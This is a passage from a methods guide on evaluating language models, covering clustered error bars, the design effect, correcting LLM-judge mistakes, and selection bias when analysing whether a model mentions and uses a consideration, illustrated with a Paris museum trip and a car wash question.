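These calculations assume independent runs. A hundred fresh conversations with the same prompt are independent evidence about that prompt, but not about unstated facts in general, because they all share whatever makes the Louvre easy or hard to remember. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one car wash question, 20 times per condition. One difference between prompts was significant (p = 0.001), but that result applies only to this question, and the paper lists the single task among its limitations.

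To generalise, the evaluator needs many items, such as closed museums, cancelled trains and restaurants that don't take cards. Runs of the same item form a *cluster*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that treating repeated answers to one question as answers to separate questions gives the wrong standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, allowing for clusters made the standard error three times as large.

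The *design effect* measures how much information clustering costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per item, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 120 prompts with 20 answers each had a ρ of 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), 8,830 responses to 350 prompts were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

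If the Paris study had the same ρ of 0.258, ten runs per item would give a design effect of about 3.3. Detecting the rise from 30% to 40% would then take about 1,170 runs per condition, spread over 117 items. Running the Paris request alone 350 times would count for fewer than four independent items, and more runs wouldn't bring it to four, because a single cluster can't count for more than 1/ρ.

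Using the same items in every condition makes the comparison more precise, because an item that is hard with filler is usually also hard with the fact supplied, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The evaluator should therefore calculate the difference for each item and then average the differences. Running each item more times also helps, but only to a limit. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

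### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Availability is usually a judge model's count of mentions, and judges make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a formula from 1978 by Rogan and Gladen. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real mentions it catches, and its *specificity*, the share of runs without a mention that it correctly leaves unflagged:

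true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 20% of runs and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the estimated share of runs with a real mention is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 17.6%. In 100 runs, the judge would catch about 16 real mentions, miss 2 and raise 4 false alarms.

The false alarms also make the removal test understate the effect of a mention. If 4 of the 20 flagged runs contained no mention, there was nothing to remove from them, so the 10 lost plans came from the other 16 runs. The effect of a real mention is then about 63 points instead of 50.

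The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled runs, which adds uncertainty. With 100 neutral runs, plus 100 labelled runs with a mention and 100 without, Lee and colleagues' recommended interval is about 8% to 29%. When mentions are rare, errors in the estimated specificity matter most, so most of the labelling should go to runs without a mention.

The formula fails for very rare mentions. A judge with 95% specificity flags 5% of runs even if none contains a mention, so an observed rate of 5% or less gives an estimate of zero or below. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which can be badly wrong. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If the judge finds almost no mentions, people should read a sample of the runs.

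A judge may also make different mistakes in different conditions. When the prompt states the closing day, the judge might count the user's mention of it as the model's. The evaluator should label some runs from each condition and give the judge instructions that suit that condition, since the judge in *The Model Says Walk* made errors because it applied one description to every version.

Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error that collecting more items can't reduce, so a second judge is a better use of the budget than a larger sample.

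### Why runs with a mention are different

In the original Paris example, comparing the neutral runs with and without a mention overstated the mention's effect by 25 points. This is *selection bias*, because the runs with a mention would have done better than the others even without it.

Selection can also hide an effect. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) ran the car wash question 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a reasoning template inside a longer prompt. The model correctly recommended driving in 2 of the 7 replies that mentioned that the car had to be there (29%) and in 4 of the 13 that didn't (31%). Mentioning the car may have made no difference. But if the model tended to mention it when it was already leaning towards walking and had an objection to explain away, the mention could have helped and still left those replies no more accurate than the rest. Seven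 replies are too few to tell, and even 700 wouldn't be enough without removing the mention and regenerating.

The same error can spoil a proper experiment. Suppose supplying the closing day raises the number of right plans from 30 to 90, and all 100 supplied runs mention it. If the evaluator compares only runs with a mention, supplying the fact seems to have no effect, because 90% of the plans are right both in the supplied runs and in the 20 neutral runs with a mention. Supplying the fact helps by bringing the closing day into runs that would otherwise miss it, and the comparison leaves out the neutral runs that did miss it.

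Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that social scientists often distort their results by selecting or dropping cases based on a variable the treatment may have affected. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a comparison of cases chosen this way generally has no causal interpretation unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. Here, supplying the closing day changes how often the model mentions it.

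Dropping runs is especially risky in mention removal, because the model may write the mention again. Suppose it does so in 4 of the 20 regenerated runs, and all 4 of those plans are right, compared with only 4 of the other 16. Dropping the 4 runs gives 25% right without a mention and an effect of 65 points. But this assumes that, without the mention, those 4 runs would have done no better than the others, and the model may have been unusually careful in the runs where it kept returning to the closing day.

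It is safer to keep all 20 runs and calculate the two extremes. If all 4 plans would have been right anyway, 8 of 20 are right without the mention and the effect is 50 points. If none would have been, only 4 of 20 are right and the effect is 70 points. The evaluator can then report an effect of 50 to 70 points without assuming anything about those 4 runs.

### Eight patterns of results

Each test can give a high or a low result, so there are eight combinations. In the table, ability is the gain over filler, and contribution is the effect of changing the fact, measured the way the car wash study measured selectivity. Measuring contribution by removing mentions instead could never produce the rows with low availability and high contribution, because a mention's overall contribution can't exceed its availability.

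| Availability | Ability | Contribution | Plausible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model uses the consideration, but not reliably | Remove the mention, to see whether writing it down matters |
| High | High | Low | The model lists it but gives it little weight until the user raises it | Make the decision closer, then change the fact again |
| High | Low | High | The model already uses it, so supplying it adds nothing | Check accuracy with filler, then try harder items |
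| High | Low | Low | The model can't act on it or gives it no weight, or another reason already settles the answer | If accuracy with filler is low, ask for an answer that takes it into account; if high, remove the other reasons |
| Low | High | High | The model sometimes uses it without writing it down, or the judge misses mentions | Read the full reasoning, then weaken the signal in the activations |
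| Low | High | Low | It rarely occurs to the model, or the supplied sentence gives away the answer | Give an open hint, and state the fact where it shouldn't change the answer |
| Low | Low | High | The model nearly always uses it without writing it down, or the edit changed something else | Check accuracy with filler, then change the fact in another way |
| Low | Low | Low | The model doesn't know it or can't use it, or it has no bearing on the answer | Ask for the fact directly, then offer two finished answers to choose between |

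The evaluator should decide in advance what size of effect is too small to matter, say anything under 10 points, and call a result low only if its whole interval lies below that threshold. Failing to reach statistical significance is not enough. If the interval runs from −5 to 30 points, the result is unknown and the next step is to collect more data.

The Paris example comes close to the seemingly contradictory combination of low availability and high contribution, with 20 mentions and a 25-point effect from changing the day. The evaluator should also try Friday, in case something else about Thursday, such as the Musée d'Orsay's late hours, affected the plans.

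A consideration with high availability and low contribution is easy to misread as empty talk. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a reasoning step *decorative* if it has minimal causal effect on the model's answer. It tests a step by slightly changing the numbers in it, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. The second version guards against overdetermination, as does deleting the short morning in the Paris example before testing the closing day.

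A model can also answer direct questions about a consideration well even when that consideration contributes little to its choices. *CARD* (2026) tested four open models that process images in a cooperative game on a grid. The models could answer questions about what their partner believed, but none used that belief effectively when choosing a move. An evaluator who had asked only the direct questions would have expected them to cooperate well. The next test is to state the partner's belief in the prompt and compare the model's moves with those it makes when the prompt contains filler instead.
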